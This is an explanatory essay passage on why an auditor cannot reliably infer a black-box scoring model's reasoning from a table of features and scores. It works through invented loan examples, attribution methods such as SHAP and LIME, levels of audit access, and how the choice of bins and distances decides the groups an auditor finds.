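# Limits of inferring a black-box model's logic from feature values and outputs alone

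## What an auditor can see of a black-box model

A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs are visible to outsiders but whose formula and inner workings are hidden. Such models score loan applicants, job candidates and prisoners up for parole. Auditors, who may be regulators, researchers or journalists, try to work out how the models produce these scores. Often they have only a table with one row per person, a column for each recorded property and a last column for the score.

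Suppose the table covers loan applicants. Sorting it, the auditor notices a cluster of people in their mid-thirties with incomes a little above €40,000, all of whom scored close to 680. Four of the rows (invented, like the two formulas further down) look like this:

| Applicant | Age | Income (thousand euros) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 42 | 678 |
| B | 36 | 41 | 677 |
| C | 33 | 43 | 681 |
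| D | 35 | 42 | 680 |

The table does not support a claim in the audit that the model scored these four alike for the same reason, probably their income. That claim infers similar reasons from similar inputs and similar scores. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, list this inference among three assumptions that researchers on explaining language-processing models had been relying on, often without saying so. In their wording, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. They presented this as an assumption and left the question of whether it holds to later work.

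### Features, scores and formulas

A *feature* is one recorded property of an input, such as age or income. The *score* is the number or decision that the model returns. Between the two stands a rule, and the rule has a *functional form*, meaning its general shape, and *feature weights*, meaning how strongly the score responds to each feature. A weighted sum is the simplest case:

score = 400 + 5 × income + 2 × age

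With income in thousands of euros, this formula yields all four scores in the table. Its weights are 5 and 2, so another thousand euros of income adds 5 points for any applicant, and another year of age adds 2.

A threshold rule has a different shape:

score = 680 if income is at least 40, otherwise 600

Age has no weight here. The weight of income depends on the applicant. For applicant A, raising income from 42 to 43 changes nothing, while reducing it from 42 to 39 lowers the score by 80 points. So a feature's weight may differ from one input to another. Both rules come within three points of every score in the table, which suggests that records may not be enough to determine the formula.

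Some real scores have a published form. In March 2026, SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, introduced a score that awards points on twelve criteria. mobiflip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, an article on a German technology blog, lists them, including up to 264 points for a record free of payment defaults, up to 94 for time at the current address, 55 for having a property loan and none for lacking one, and 38 for a completed identity check. The twelve maximums add up to 999, the top of the scale, so the score is a plain sum of points, except that a person with an open default gets no score, regardless of the other eleven criteria.

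An auditor's table may lack a feature that the model received, or contain one that it never did. Even a feature outside the model's formula can be linked to the score through a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about another because the two are correlated. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) gives the classic case of redlining in housing loans. The decision process left out race but used the zip code, which is strongly linked to race in a segregated area. Leaving out race does not remove its link to the decisions, because the zip code still carries information about it.

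### Two senses of "reasoning"

People who ask about a model's reasoning may be asking how the score would change if given features changed (*dependence*) or what steps the model takes to arrive at the score (*internal computation*).

Two programs can both implement the weighted sum above in different ways. The first multiplies and adds, while the second looks up the score in a stored table that covers every combination of age and income. If an applicant's age or income changes, both programs' scores change by the same amount. The programs therefore have the same dependence, but their internal computation has almost nothing in common. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of explanations for models that handle images and text together, makes the general point that two processes that take the same inputs and give them similar relevance do not necessarily perform similar operations on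 them. From here on, "dependence" and "internal computation" each have only the meaning given above.

A model's dependence on a feature is easy to confuse with other meanings of the feature's "importance". *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) separates three meanings: changing the feature could alter the real outcome, such as whether the borrower repays; removing it could make the model's predictions less accurate; or changing it could shift the prediction. Only the third is dependence. A model can depend heavily on a feature that has no effect on repayment, which an auditor would want to catch.

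Even knowing the formula does not settle why an applicant received a particular score. The weighted sum shows that applicant A would score 718 with an income of 50. But there is no single answer to why A scored 678, because income, age and the starting value of 400 all contributed, and the formula does not determine how to divide the credit among them. Mase and his co-authors compare this with a candidate who loses an election by 10,000 votes after one issue cost her 11,000. Blaming that issue seems less fair once we learn that ten issues, singly or in combination, each swung more than 10,000 votes.

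### Records, queries and internals

How much of this an auditor can find out depends on the level of access, and three levels matter here.

*Records only* means access to past inputs and scores without the ability to request new ones. Public U.S. mortgage data are an example. CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available* announced that anyone can download loan-level information for 2025 from about 4,768 lenders and other filers, modified to protect consumers' privacy. A reader can sort and group the rows but cannot add an invented applicant and learn what the lender would have decided.

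*Query access* is the ability to send a model inputs of one's choice and read the scores. A person uses it when they fill in an online insurance form twice, with a different age the second time, to see how the quote changes. Programs do the same through an API, an interface that takes requests and returns answers. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) used an API to have OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano sort résumés for an IT job. They could send it any résumé, but OpenAI does not release the model's internal numbers.

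*Internal access* is the ability to inspect the model's weights, activations or code. A bank's risk staff have it if they can open the file that holds the bank's scoring formula. In a neural network, "weights" are the numbers set by training, often millions or more, and activations are the intermediate values the network computes from an input. A single weight in this sense usually doesn't correspond to any one feature, so an auditor who reads it has not necessarily learned a feature weight.

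SCHUFA's customers now have a limited form of internal access. Vogt's *SCHUFA-Geheimnis gelüftet* (2026), on the finance site finanzen.net, reports that the bureau discloses the formula in an online account so that people can recompute their own score. The same article notes that banks decide on loans by their own rules and with additional data, so someone who can reproduce the score exactly may still not know why a bank refused the loan. The published score also may not be the only one. ntv's *Bericht* (2026), a German news item of 30 September, relays a report that SCHUFA also works with "invisible" creditworthiness scores.

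Much of the literature divides access differently, and its most common term, "black-box", can mislead because papers use it for different levels of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. This is query access, one step above having only records. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses the term in the same way. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means having only inputs, outputs and externally observable behaviour, typically as a regulator or response team that arrives after an incident and may well have only logs. Readers therefore have to check whether a "black-box" audit used a fixed table or thousands of fresh queries, since the term may describe either.

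Casper and his co-authors distinguish two levels above query access. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives the full view. Both are forms of internal access. They also count "outside-the-box" access to things like documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, which can come with any of the other levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders often get only API access to the most advanced AI systems, and that even this is at the developer's discretion. How much access an audit needs is disputed, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that it varies with the task.

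### Dividing a score among features

A *feature attribution* divides one score among the features. The two most widely used methods are SHAP and LIME. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which returns one number per feature. These numbers add up to the difference between the model's average score and the score being explained. For a weighted sum of independent features, each number is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the average. If the average applicant is 40 years old with an income of 38, the average score under the formula above is 670. Applicant A gets +20 for income and −12 for age, which makes 678. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input, gets the model's score for each, and fits a short weighted sum to the results,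 counting the copies nearest the original most. The weights of that sum are the explanation, and they describe the model only near that input. If the auditor cannot open the model, both methods need many new scores from it. Rawal and colleagues report that, by default, SHAP makes about 500 additional calls to the model for each prediction it explains, and LIME makes 5,000. An auditor who has only records cannot run either method on the model itself.

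A few methods do work from records. Of the eight that Mase and colleagues compared, only their own, cohort Shapley, needed nothing beyond recorded predictions. It starts with the whole table, narrows it to the rows that resemble the target on one or more features, and credits the features with the resulting changes in the average score. Rule of Thumb, by Rawal and colleagues, fits a single additive formula to the whole table while randomly hiding features. It returns how much knowing a feature's value should change one's guess at the score.

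These numbers describe how features and scores vary together in the records, which can differ, even in sign, from how the model's scores depend on the features. Rawal and colleagues used both SHAP and Rule of Thumb to explain a diabetes model's prediction for a 30-year-old with a glucose level of 99. The person's age raised the predicted probability in the SHAP explanation but lowered it in the Rule of Thumb explanation. Both explanations can be correct, because SHAP estimates how the prediction changes when the age moves from its average to 30, while Rule of Thumb measures what knowing that someone is 30 suggests about the prediction, including the influence of whatever else tends to come with being 30.

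### Exploring and establishing

Exploring a table means looking through it for things worth checking, while establishing a finding requires evidence that would have been different if the finding were false. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of research on interpreting language models, makes a similar distinction. It holds that correlations can be enough for scientists who will go on to test their hypothesis in a controlled experiment, but that explaining why a model made a specific prediction requires causal evidence.

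Grouping and cohort Shapley are both exploratory methods. Because cohort Shapley works on associations, it can assign importance to race in a model that never received race as an input. Mase and his co-authors consider this an advantage because it can reveal proxies. A large value for a protected variable is a reason to look at the zip codes, but their earlier *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) cautions that it does not by itself prove redlining.

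Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of the test posts. The word "Posting", which has no bearing on either subject, appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Someone with only the posts and the predictions could have found this pattern without knowing whether the classifier used the word. LIME, which had the classifier score altered copies of a post, identified "Posting" as one of the words behind the prediction.

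An explanation can also be convincing without accurately describing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case. "They scored alike because they earn alike" is plausible in this sense because people expect lenders to care about income, an expectation that doesn't come from the table.

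An auditor can still use records to settle some questions, mostly by ruling claims out. Applicants A and D have the same income but different scores, 678 and 680. If the same model scored both, and it always returns the same score for the same input, then income alone does not determine the score, and the threshold rule is not exactly right. The difference may come from age, since A is a year younger than D, or from something the table leaves out. To find out whether age caused it, the auditor would need the score of an applicant identical to A in everything except age, and the table may not contain one.

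## Why similar inputs with similar scores can have different reasons

Inferring similar reasons from similar inputs and scores can fail in three ways, and ruling out one does not rule out the other two. Several formulas may fit the records, each depending on the features differently. A single formula, even one the auditor has in full, may respond to one feature for one applicant and to another feature for a similar applicant. Two programs that return identical scores for every possible input may also compute them by different steps.

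### Several formulas can fit the same records

Suppose a model receives two features, x1 and x2, and the table has three rows. The inputs (2,2), (4,4) and (6,6) scored 20, 40 and 60. At least four simple rules reproduce these scores exactly:

| Rule | (2,2) | (4,4) | (6,6) | (6,2), not in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10·x1 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 10·x2 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 5·x1 + 5·x2 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
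| 10·max(x1, x2) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The rule 10·x1 gives the second feature no weight, and 10·x2 gives the first none. The weighted sum gives each a weight of 5. Under the maximum rule, the weight depends on the direction of the change: at (4,4), raising x1 to 5 raises the score to 50, but lowering it to 3 leaves the score at 40. An auditor who groups the three rows and reports that x1 drove the scores has picked one of these rules without evidence. The score at (6,2), if the auditor could get it, might not identify the rule either. A score of 20 would fit only 10·x2 and a score of 40 only the weighted sum, but a score of 60 would fit both 10·x1 and the maximum rule, which differ only where x2 is larger than x1.

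More rows of the same kind would not show what happens when one feature rises alone, since x1 equals x2 in every row. Real tables usually have a milder form of this problem, because features such as age and years of employment tend to rise together.

If a function f fits the records and a function g equals zero on every record, then f + g fits the records as well as f does, whatever values g takes elsewhere. In the example, x1 − x2 is zero in all three rows, so the auditor can add any multiple of it to 10·x1. Adding it −10 times gives 10·x2, and adding it −5 times gives the weighted sum. Adding it 90 times gives 100·x1 − 90·x2, which also fits perfectly but has a large negative weight on x2 and scores (6,2) at 420. If the rule is a weighted sum of the two features, the auditor can infer from the records that the weights add up to 10, but not the size or sign of either weight.

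*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies two-layer linear networks, which are simple neural networks whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs. It shows that the training data don't constrain how a network responds to changes in directions the data never cover. The same holds for an auditor who fits a weighted sum to records. Here the records cover the direction in which x1 and x2 rise together, but not the one in which x1 rises while x2 falls.

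The paper singles out the solutions whose overall formula has the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. In the example, that formula is 5·x1 + 5·x2. Some standard fitting software returns this formula whenever several fit the data equally well. An auditor who sees the two equal weights may take them for a finding about the model, when they come from how the software chooses among those formulas.

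The records also leave the rule open between one row and the next. Take a single feature x, with the values 2, 4 and 6 again scoring 20, 40 and 60. The formula

10·x + 5·(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 6)

fits all three, because the added product is zero at each of them. It gives 45 at x = 3 and 35 at x = 5. Around the middle record, then, a higher value lowers the score, although the three records rise in a straight line.

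Outside knowledge about a model's rule eliminates some candidate rules, but it may not settle the reason for a decision. Liu and Lorini's *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (2022) treats a black box as the set of all classifiers compatible with what an observer knows. (The related term "Rashomon set" covers all models of a given class that fit the same data about equally well.) Its example is a program that accepts or rejects conference papers on four yes-or-no features: significance, originality, clarity and anonymity. A submitting author knows that the program accepts papers with all four, rejects papers that are not anonymous, and never changes an acceptance to a rejection because a merit was added. Counting the possibilities gives 19 rules that meet these conditions.

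Suppose a paper is significant, original and anonymous but unclear. One of the 19 rules accepts anonymous papers that are original or clear, and another accepts anonymous papers that are significant. Both accept this paper, but the smallest set of features that guarantees acceptance is originality and anonymity under the first rule, and significance and anonymity under the second. No set is the smallest for both rules, because neither pair guarantees acceptance under the other rule, and all three features together include one more than either rule requires.

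The author can still say that a breach of anonymity is enough for the actual program to reject a paper, because this is true under every rule in the set, even though she doesn't know which rule the program uses. Similarly, an auditor can safely report a claim about reasons if it holds for every function compatible with the records and with what the auditor knows independently.

### One formula can treat neighbours differently

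Now suppose the auditor has the formula. A lender scores applicants under 25 as 500 + 20 × years employed, and applicants 25 and older as 300 + 75 × years of credit history. Two applicants, aged 24 and 25, each have five years of employment and four years of credit history, and both score 600.

| Change to the application | Applicant aged 24 | Applicant aged 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 600 |
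| Two more years of employment | 640 | 600 |
| Two more years of credit history | 600 | 750 |

Each change alters only one entry, as the definition of dependence requires. Actually waiting two years could change both age and credit history. The younger applicant would then be 26, and if both applicants had six years of credit history by that time, both would score 750.

The two applicants' records match in employment, credit history and score, and differ by one year in age, so almost any grouping method would put them together. If the auditor then averaged the effect of employment over the pair, another year of employment would appear to add 10 points, although it adds 20 for one applicant and none for the other.

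The scores are equal only because of the numbers chosen. With three years of credit history instead of four, the applicants would have scored 600 and 525. An auditor with a table of many applicants on both sides of 25 would therefore probably find the break, if they looked for it before pooling the rows. Grouping makes the break harder to find, because it selects the pairs whose scores happen to agree.

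Liu and Lorini's conference example also has such a pair. Under the rule that accepts anonymous papers if they are original or clear, a paper that is significant, original and anonymous is accepted because it is original, while one that is significant, clear and anonymous is accepted because it is clear. Under the significance rule, both are accepted because they are significant. Whether the two papers share a reason therefore depends on which rule the program uses, and the outputs for these papers don't reveal the rule, since both rules accept both papers.

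A trained model can behave this way even if nobody wrote a cut-off into it. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) compared explanations of neighbouring inputs from two popular methods that work by altering the input. The explanations were fairly stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between some neighbours for a neural network. Some of this variation may have come from the methods themselves, which often disagreed with each other, so the network's dependence on its features may not have varied as much. Either way, an explanation of one row in a group may not apply to a similar row.

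### One function can be computed in different ways

Even an auditor who knew the score for every possible input would not know how the model calculates it. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A program can compute y = x1·x2·x3 by multiplying x1 and x2 first, or x2 and x3 first. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, both orders give 24.

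The paper then applies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that needs access to the model's internals. LRP works backwards through the calculation from the output, and the version used here splits the credit equally between the two factors at each multiplication. If the program multiplied x1 and x2 first and then multiplied the result by x3, LRP gives 12 to x3 and 6 each to x1 and x2. If it multiplied x2 and x3 first, LRP gives 12 to x1 and 6 each to x2 and x3.

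| | x1 = 2 | x2 = 3 | x3 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP credit, x1 and x2 first | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| LRP credit, x2 and x3 first | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Drop in the output if the input becomes 0 (either order) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Slope of the output (either order) | 12 | 8 | 6 |

The bottom two rows describe dependence, and the order of multiplication does not change them. LRP again gave diverging attributions when You and colleagues trained small networks on images of handwritten digits, using designs that differed only in the order of such multiplications. They count this as a defect because they hold that networks computing the same function should receive the same explanation. They are right if the question is about dependence, but someone asking about internal computation needs a method that shows such differences.

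Whether a model handles two inputs "in the same way" can depend on its intermediate steps. For example, the rule 5·x1 + 5·x2 gives a score of 40 for both (6,2) and (2,6). A program that adds the features before multiplying by 5 reduces both inputs to 8, and they are indistinguishable from then on. A program that multiplies first gets 30 and 10 for one input and 10 and 30 for the other, so their values match only at the final score.

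Braun and colleagues show that two-layer linear networks can solve the same task with very different intermediate values. For a task in which the network places items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that achieved the least possible error and whose intermediate values formed the shape of an elephant when plotted. In networks of this kind, the similarity between two items' intermediate values need not reflect how the task relates them.

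This freedom has limits. If a network solves the task with the smallest possible weights, the training data fully determine how similar its intermediate representations of different inputs are. These similarities are also restricted if the network's output must withstand small random changes to its weights. Knowing how a developer trained a model can therefore narrow down its internal computation, but a table of inputs and scores does not contain that information.

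In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) call a property of a model testable by an audit if any two models that agree on every input must also agree on the property. They prove that an audit can test whether changing a given feature ever changes the decision. The order in which a program multiplies numbers is not testable, so no number of queries will reveal it. Access to a model's internals may not settle how it computes its outputs either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits (parts of a network that carry out a task) can reproduce the same behaviour perfectly, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recovered structurally distinct circuits for a single computation.

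The examples so far compare two programs, but an auditor usually has only one. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that a single trained network tends to contain several mechanisms for the same function when one would be enough. If that hypothesis is right, a network could use different mechanisms to score two applicants with similar feature values, even when the score depends on every feature in the same way for both.

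### When grouping is justified

Under some assumptions, an auditor can infer from similar rows that the model depends on the features in similar ways. The strongest is that the model is a weighted sum of the recorded features. If the auditor knows this and has enough independent records, they can calculate the weights. With two features and a starting value there are three unknowns, so the auditor needs three records whose inputs do not lie on one line. The inputs (2,2), (4,4) and (6,6) lie on one line, so they are not enough. If the table also contained (6,2) with a score of 40, the only weighted sum that fit all the records would be 5·x1 + 5·x2.

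The four loan applicants from the opening example pass this test. Applicants A and D have the same income and differ by one year in age and 2 points in score, so the weight of age is 2. Applicant C is a year younger than A, earns a thousand euros more and scores 3 points higher, so the weight of income is 5. These weights also give the correct score for applicant B. This assumes that the score is a weighted sum of age and income and that the table gives it exactly.

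If the lender had rounded the scores to whole points, the same four rows would fit any weight from 1 to 3 for age and from 3 to 7 for income. Even when the form of the rule is certain, weights estimated from such similar applicants can be far off, because small errors in the scores are divided by small differences in the features.

Grouping similar rows also adds nothing in this case. A weighted sum uses the same weights for everyone, so A's score depends on the features in the same way as that of a 70-year-old applicant with ten times the income. The conclusion follows from knowing that the rule is a weighted sum.

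Yadav and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no decisions, an auditor who knows a classifier is linear can find out with a single query whether it uses a given feature, provided that each answer comes with the nearest input that would have received the opposite decision. The shortest way across a straight boundary runs in the direction of the weights, so if the nearest opposite case has the same value for the feature as the original input, the feature's weight is zero.

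An auditor who does not know that the model is linear might group only rows with similar SHAP values as well as similar inputs and scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows why this is not enough. Its result covers SHAP and other methods that share its adding-up property and treat each feature separately if the features do not interact. In moderately rich classes of models, including typical neural networks, two models can have the same attribution for an input but behave arbitrarily differently near it. An auditor therefore cannot count on the attribution to predict better than random guessing whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score.

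If a model has only one feature, that feature's attribution has to equal the score minus the average score, for example 600 − 550 = 50. The attribution is 50 whether the model's score is rising or falling at that point as the feature increases. The result does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods identify the weights correctly.

A weaker assumption than linearity is that the model's dependence changes slowly from one input to the next. The *gradient* of a score at an input is the list of its slopes there, one for each feature, so it collects the feature weights at that point. Suppose there is a number M such that, for any two inputs x and x′ in the region of interest,

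‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ M · ‖x − x′‖

Here ∇f is the gradient of the score, and the double bars measure length. The inequality means that the gradients at two neighbouring inputs differ by at most M times the distance between the inputs. *SAFARI* (2022), a paper on testing the robustness of explanations, defines a smooth function by this condition. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) derives the bound from the function's second derivatives. If they stay below a limit L around an input, the gradient changes by at most L·r within a distance r.

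Whether the bound is useful depends on the size of M. Suppose the weight of income is 5 for applicant A, and D is at distance 1 from A. If M is 0.1, D's weight is between 4.9 and 5.1, and an auditor can reasonably say that the score depends on income in the same way for both. If M is 10, D's weight could be anything from −5 to 15. Even when M is small, an auditor can use the bound to establish that A and D have similar weights without knowing what those weights are.

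The inequality does not require similar scores either, since it includes only the distance between inputs. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) proves a related bound in which equal scores do matter. All inputs that score 680, for example, can be pictured as a surface. For a smooth neural network, under some further conditions, the direction of the gradient changes between two points on that surface by at most the surface's greatest curvature times the distance between the points. This direction captures the relative importance of the features, so the bound comes close to what the auditor wants to know.

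The theorem, however, uses distance along the surface. If the surface is strongly curved, two applicants who are close together in the table can be far apart along it, and the theorem then allows their gradients to be very different. The limit on the curvature depends on the network's weights, which an auditor with only the records does not have.

Some rules have no finite M. The rule 10·max(x1, x2) gives 40.1 for both (4.01, 4) and (4, 4.01), but the score responds only to x1 at the first input and only to x2 at the second. The gradients differ by about 14 over a distance of about 0.014, so M must be at least 1,000, and pairs closer to the diagonal require a larger M. The lender's cut-off at 25 also has no finite M, nor do decision trees or any other rule with a jump or a kink.

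### Why a table cannot establish M

Three equally spaced records can set a lower bound on M. If the values 2, 4 and 6 had scored 20, 40 and 90, the average slope would have risen from 10 between the first two values to 25 between the last two, so M would have to be at least 7.5. A table can therefore refute a claim that M is small, but it cannot confirm one. The scores 20, 40 and 60 fit the straight line 10·x, for which M is zero, but they also fit 10·x + 5·(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 6), whose slope is 50 at x = 2 and −10 at x = 4, so that M is at least 30. Replacing the 5 with 500 raises this lower bound to 3,000 without changing any of the recorded scores.

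Statisticians have the same problem when they estimate a simpler quantity, the Lipschitz constant, which is the maximum steepness of a function. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, points out that it is impossible to estimate an upper bound on this constant without sampling every input, because the function may be steepest where nobody sampled. Samples can still give a lower bound. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) notes that the estimates from one established rule never reach an upper bound at any finite sample size. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) observes that a single pair of points can make the constant arbitrarily large even when the function is nearly flat everywhere else. The lender's rule has such pairs. For example, the score of an applicant with five years of employment and two of credit history drops from 600 to 450 on her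 25th birthday.

Keslin proves that his lower bound approaches the true constant as the number of randomly chosen inputs grows without limit. But an audit table contains only the people who happened to apply, so it may omit whole regions of possible inputs. M is also harder to estimate than the Lipschitz constant, because it limits how fast the slopes change and the table records only scores. A usable M therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as the model's code, its weights or a documented constraint on how the developer built it.

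### Whether simple rules are likelier

An auditor may object that no lender would use a formula like 10·x + 5·(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 6), and that the simplest rule that fits the records is probably the right one because simple rules are likelier than contrived ones. This objection has some merit. Anyone who predicts a score from past scores has to prefer some rules over others, and in most settings a straight line through 20, 40 and 60 is a better guess than a curve that dips in the middle.

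A preference for simplicity helps much less in choosing among the four rules in the first table. All four predict the three recorded scores perfectly, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, the records leave their relative odds unchanged. An auditor who thought 10·x1 three times as likely as 10·x2 before seeing the table should still think so afterwards, and a thousand more rows with x1 equal to x2 would not change that. The odds depend entirely on what the auditor believed beforehand, and a preference for simplicity gives no reason to favor either of these two rules because they are equally simple.

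It is also unclear what counts as simple. The maximum rule is short in a programming language with a built-in maximum function and longer in one without it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. They note that this length can differ by an arbitrarily large amount between two languages, and that deciding which languages are reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

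Their main result bears on internal computation. They ask whether an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation can infer what that person wants. The observer has to split the behaviour into a set of goals and a way of pursuing them. Someone who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, or dislike tea and choose as badly as possible. The second description is hardly longer than the first, since it only reverses the goal and the method. Descriptions in which the person has no preferences and just follows a fixed pattern are among the simplest.

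Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is partly informal and holds only for languages they regard as reasonable. It also concerns a person with goals, which a credit score is not. But the observer in their problem has more information than any auditor could get from queries, as well as a preference for simplicity, and still cannot tell how the behaviour comes about.

A preference for simple rules can justify predicting the scores of new applicants who resemble the old ones, and testing 10·x1 before 100·x1 − 90·x2. The preference is better justified when it rests on facts about the field. For example, SCHUFA's published score is close to a plain sum of points, and an auditor who knows that a lender uses this type of scorecard has evidence for a weighted sum beyond the table. Without such facts, an auditor who reports that the model relied on x1 is presenting an expectation as a finding.

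A model's simplicity also doesn't make it likely that similar inputs get their scores for the same reason. The lender's rule fits in two short lines, but it scores a 24-year-old on employment and a 25-year-old on credit history.

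## How the choice of distance and bins decides the groups

An auditor who groups similar rows of a table has to define similarity, because the table contains no definition. The auditor can either divide columns into ranges or choose a formula for the distance between two rows. Another auditor who chooses a different definition can get different groups from the same table, and so make a different guess about the model's logic.

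### Score bands and bins

The simplest method is to sort the rows into score bands. The auditor chooses the number of bands and their edges. In the opening example, loan applicants A, B, C and D have scores of 678, 677, 681 and 680. An edge at 680 puts A and B in one band and C and D in another, even though A and D are only 2 points apart. If the nearest edges are at 650 and 700, all four are in the same band.

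Rows in the same band may have nothing else in common. Under the weighted sum from that example, a 65-year-old earning €30,000 scores 680, the same as D, who is 35 and earns €42,000.

Binning affects a feature the way banding affects the score. The auditor can make the bins equally wide or give each the same number of people, and must also choose where the first one starts. Ten-year age bins that start at 25 separate A, who is 34, from D, who is 35, and group D with people as old as 44. Bins that start at 30 keep all four applicants together. If the model switches rules at 25, as in the lender example, a bin from 20 to 29 mixes applicants from both sides of the cut-off. The auditor could avoid this by placing a bin edge at the cut-off, but only if they know where it is.

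Binning can also change which features seem to matter. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invented lender that rejects Ann, who is 30. The other three people in the lender's data are 40, 40 and 50. Ann's age is low for this group, so SHAP gives it a large role in her rejection. If the lender replaces the ages with "below 50" and "50 and above", Ann has the same value as two of the other three people, and her age seems to matter much less.

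Hwang and her co-authors then ran two experiments on census survey data from Virginia for 2018. One dataset had 46,144 people, and the model predicted whether each earned more than $50,000. The other had 25,524 people, and the model predicted whether each had public health insurance.

The first experiment used a new model for each set of bins, trained on the same binned data that SHAP received. With five or ten age bins in the income data, age moved by as many as 20 places in the feature rankings for some people. (The rankings are that long because each category of a feature such as race has its own column.) Where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. But this experiment changed the model as well as the explanation. A model trained on five age bins cannot respond to age differences within a bin, so some of the fall probably reflects a real change in how much the model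 depends on age.

The second experiment kept the model fixed. The researchers trained it on exact ages and binned the ages only in the data they gave to SHAP. For one person in the income data, twelve equally wide age bins, each represented by its median age, reduced the SHAP value of age from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved age from first to fifth place among the features.

They also had a program search for the bin edges that made age look least important, then counted how often the SHAP values still added up to the model's original decision. Depending on the number of bins, the values did so for 89 to 95 per cent of people in the income data and 94 to 97 per cent in the insurance data. Race was even easier to hide. In the insurance data, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, and the explanations still matched the decisions for 98 per cent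 of people.

The mismatches arise because SHAP is given a typical age for the bin instead of the person's exact age, so it explains the model's score for a slightly different person. An auditor who sees only the finished explanations would have trouble noticing this, because nearly all of them agree with the decisions.

Hwang and colleagues tested age and race separately, so their results don't show what happens when a vendor bins several sensitive features at once. The experiments also required query access. But an auditor who has only records faces a similar problem if the organisation binned the ages before handing over the table, since no later analysis can recover the differences within a bin. The auditor should ask for the raw values, and for the values the model received if those differ.

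### A distance needs weights

Clustering methods need no bins. They measure how far apart two rows are and put nearby rows together. Consider three applicants:

| Applicant | Income (euros) | Age |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 30 |
| B | 40,000 | 50 |
| C | 60,000 | 30 |

Euros and years have no common unit, so the auditor has to invent one. Suppose 10,000 euros of income and 10 years of age each count as one unit. A common formula for the distance is then

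distance = √((income difference)² + (w × age difference)²)

where w is the weight the auditor gives to age. With w = 1, A is 2 units from B, because of their ages, and 2 units from C, because of their incomes. Changing w breaks the tie:

| Weight of age (w) | Distance from A to B | Distance from A to C | A's nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | B and C equally |
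| 2 | 4 | 2 | C |

If a group contains A and B, an auditor will notice that both earn €40,000 and may suspect that income explains their scores. If it contains A and C instead, the auditor will notice that both are 30 and may suspect age, even though the applicants, their scores and the model are the same.

The weight w is part of the auditor's distance formula, whereas a feature weight is part of the model. The groups would reflect the model's dependence on age and income only if the distance weighted each difference by its effect on the score. If the model is the weighted sum from the opening example, with 5 points per thousand euros and 2 points per year, the 20 years between A and B make a difference of 40 points and the €20,000 between A and C makes a difference of 100, so A belongs with B. If the model gave 1 point per thousand euros and 8 points per year, the age difference would be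 worth 160 points and the income difference 20, so A would belong with C.

The auditor therefore needs to know the model's feature weights to choose the right distance, but was forming groups to learn about those weights. Even if the auditor knew the model, often no single distance would be right for every applicant, because the weights can differ between applicants, as they do on either side of the lender's cut-off at 25.

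A common way to avoid choosing weights is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. This still sets weights, but they now depend on the other people in the table. If the standard deviation is 10 years for age and €5,000 for income, A is 2 units from B and 4 from C. If a few very rich applicants are then added and raise the standard deviation of income to €40,000, A is still 2 units from B but only half a unit from C, so A's nearest neighbour changes from B to C even though the data for all three are the same.

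Some auditors include the score in the distance so that each cluster contains rows with similar features and scores. The score then needs a weight too, and if that weight is very large, the clusters become score bands. The auditor also has to choose a clustering method and either the number of clusters or a rule for when to stop splitting them.

### Clustering a rule that was already known

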